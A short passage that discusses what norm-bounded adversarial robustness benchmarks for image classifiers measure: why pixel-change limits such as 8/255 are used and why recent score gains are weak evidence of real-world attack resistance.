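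One defense of the benchmark is that it was never meant to describe real attackers. Kohli's group treated small pixel changes as a way to test whether a system generalizes beyond its training examples. Tsipras and colleagues called norm limits a standard benchmark and said the right set of changes depends on the application. A precise limit also makes scores comparable, and the proof by Tramèr and colleagues suggests that a limit based on human perception would be very hard to define.

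The benchmark can also serve as a minimum requirement, because an attacker who can make any change of up to 8/255, as well as other changes, will do at least as well as one restricted to that limit. The leading model's accuracy on these test images can be no higher than 73.71% against such an attacker. But many real attackers can't control individual pixels or see the model's gradients, and the score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on accuracy against them. The rise from 66% to 74% since 2021 is therefore weak evidence that any system in use has become harder to attack.
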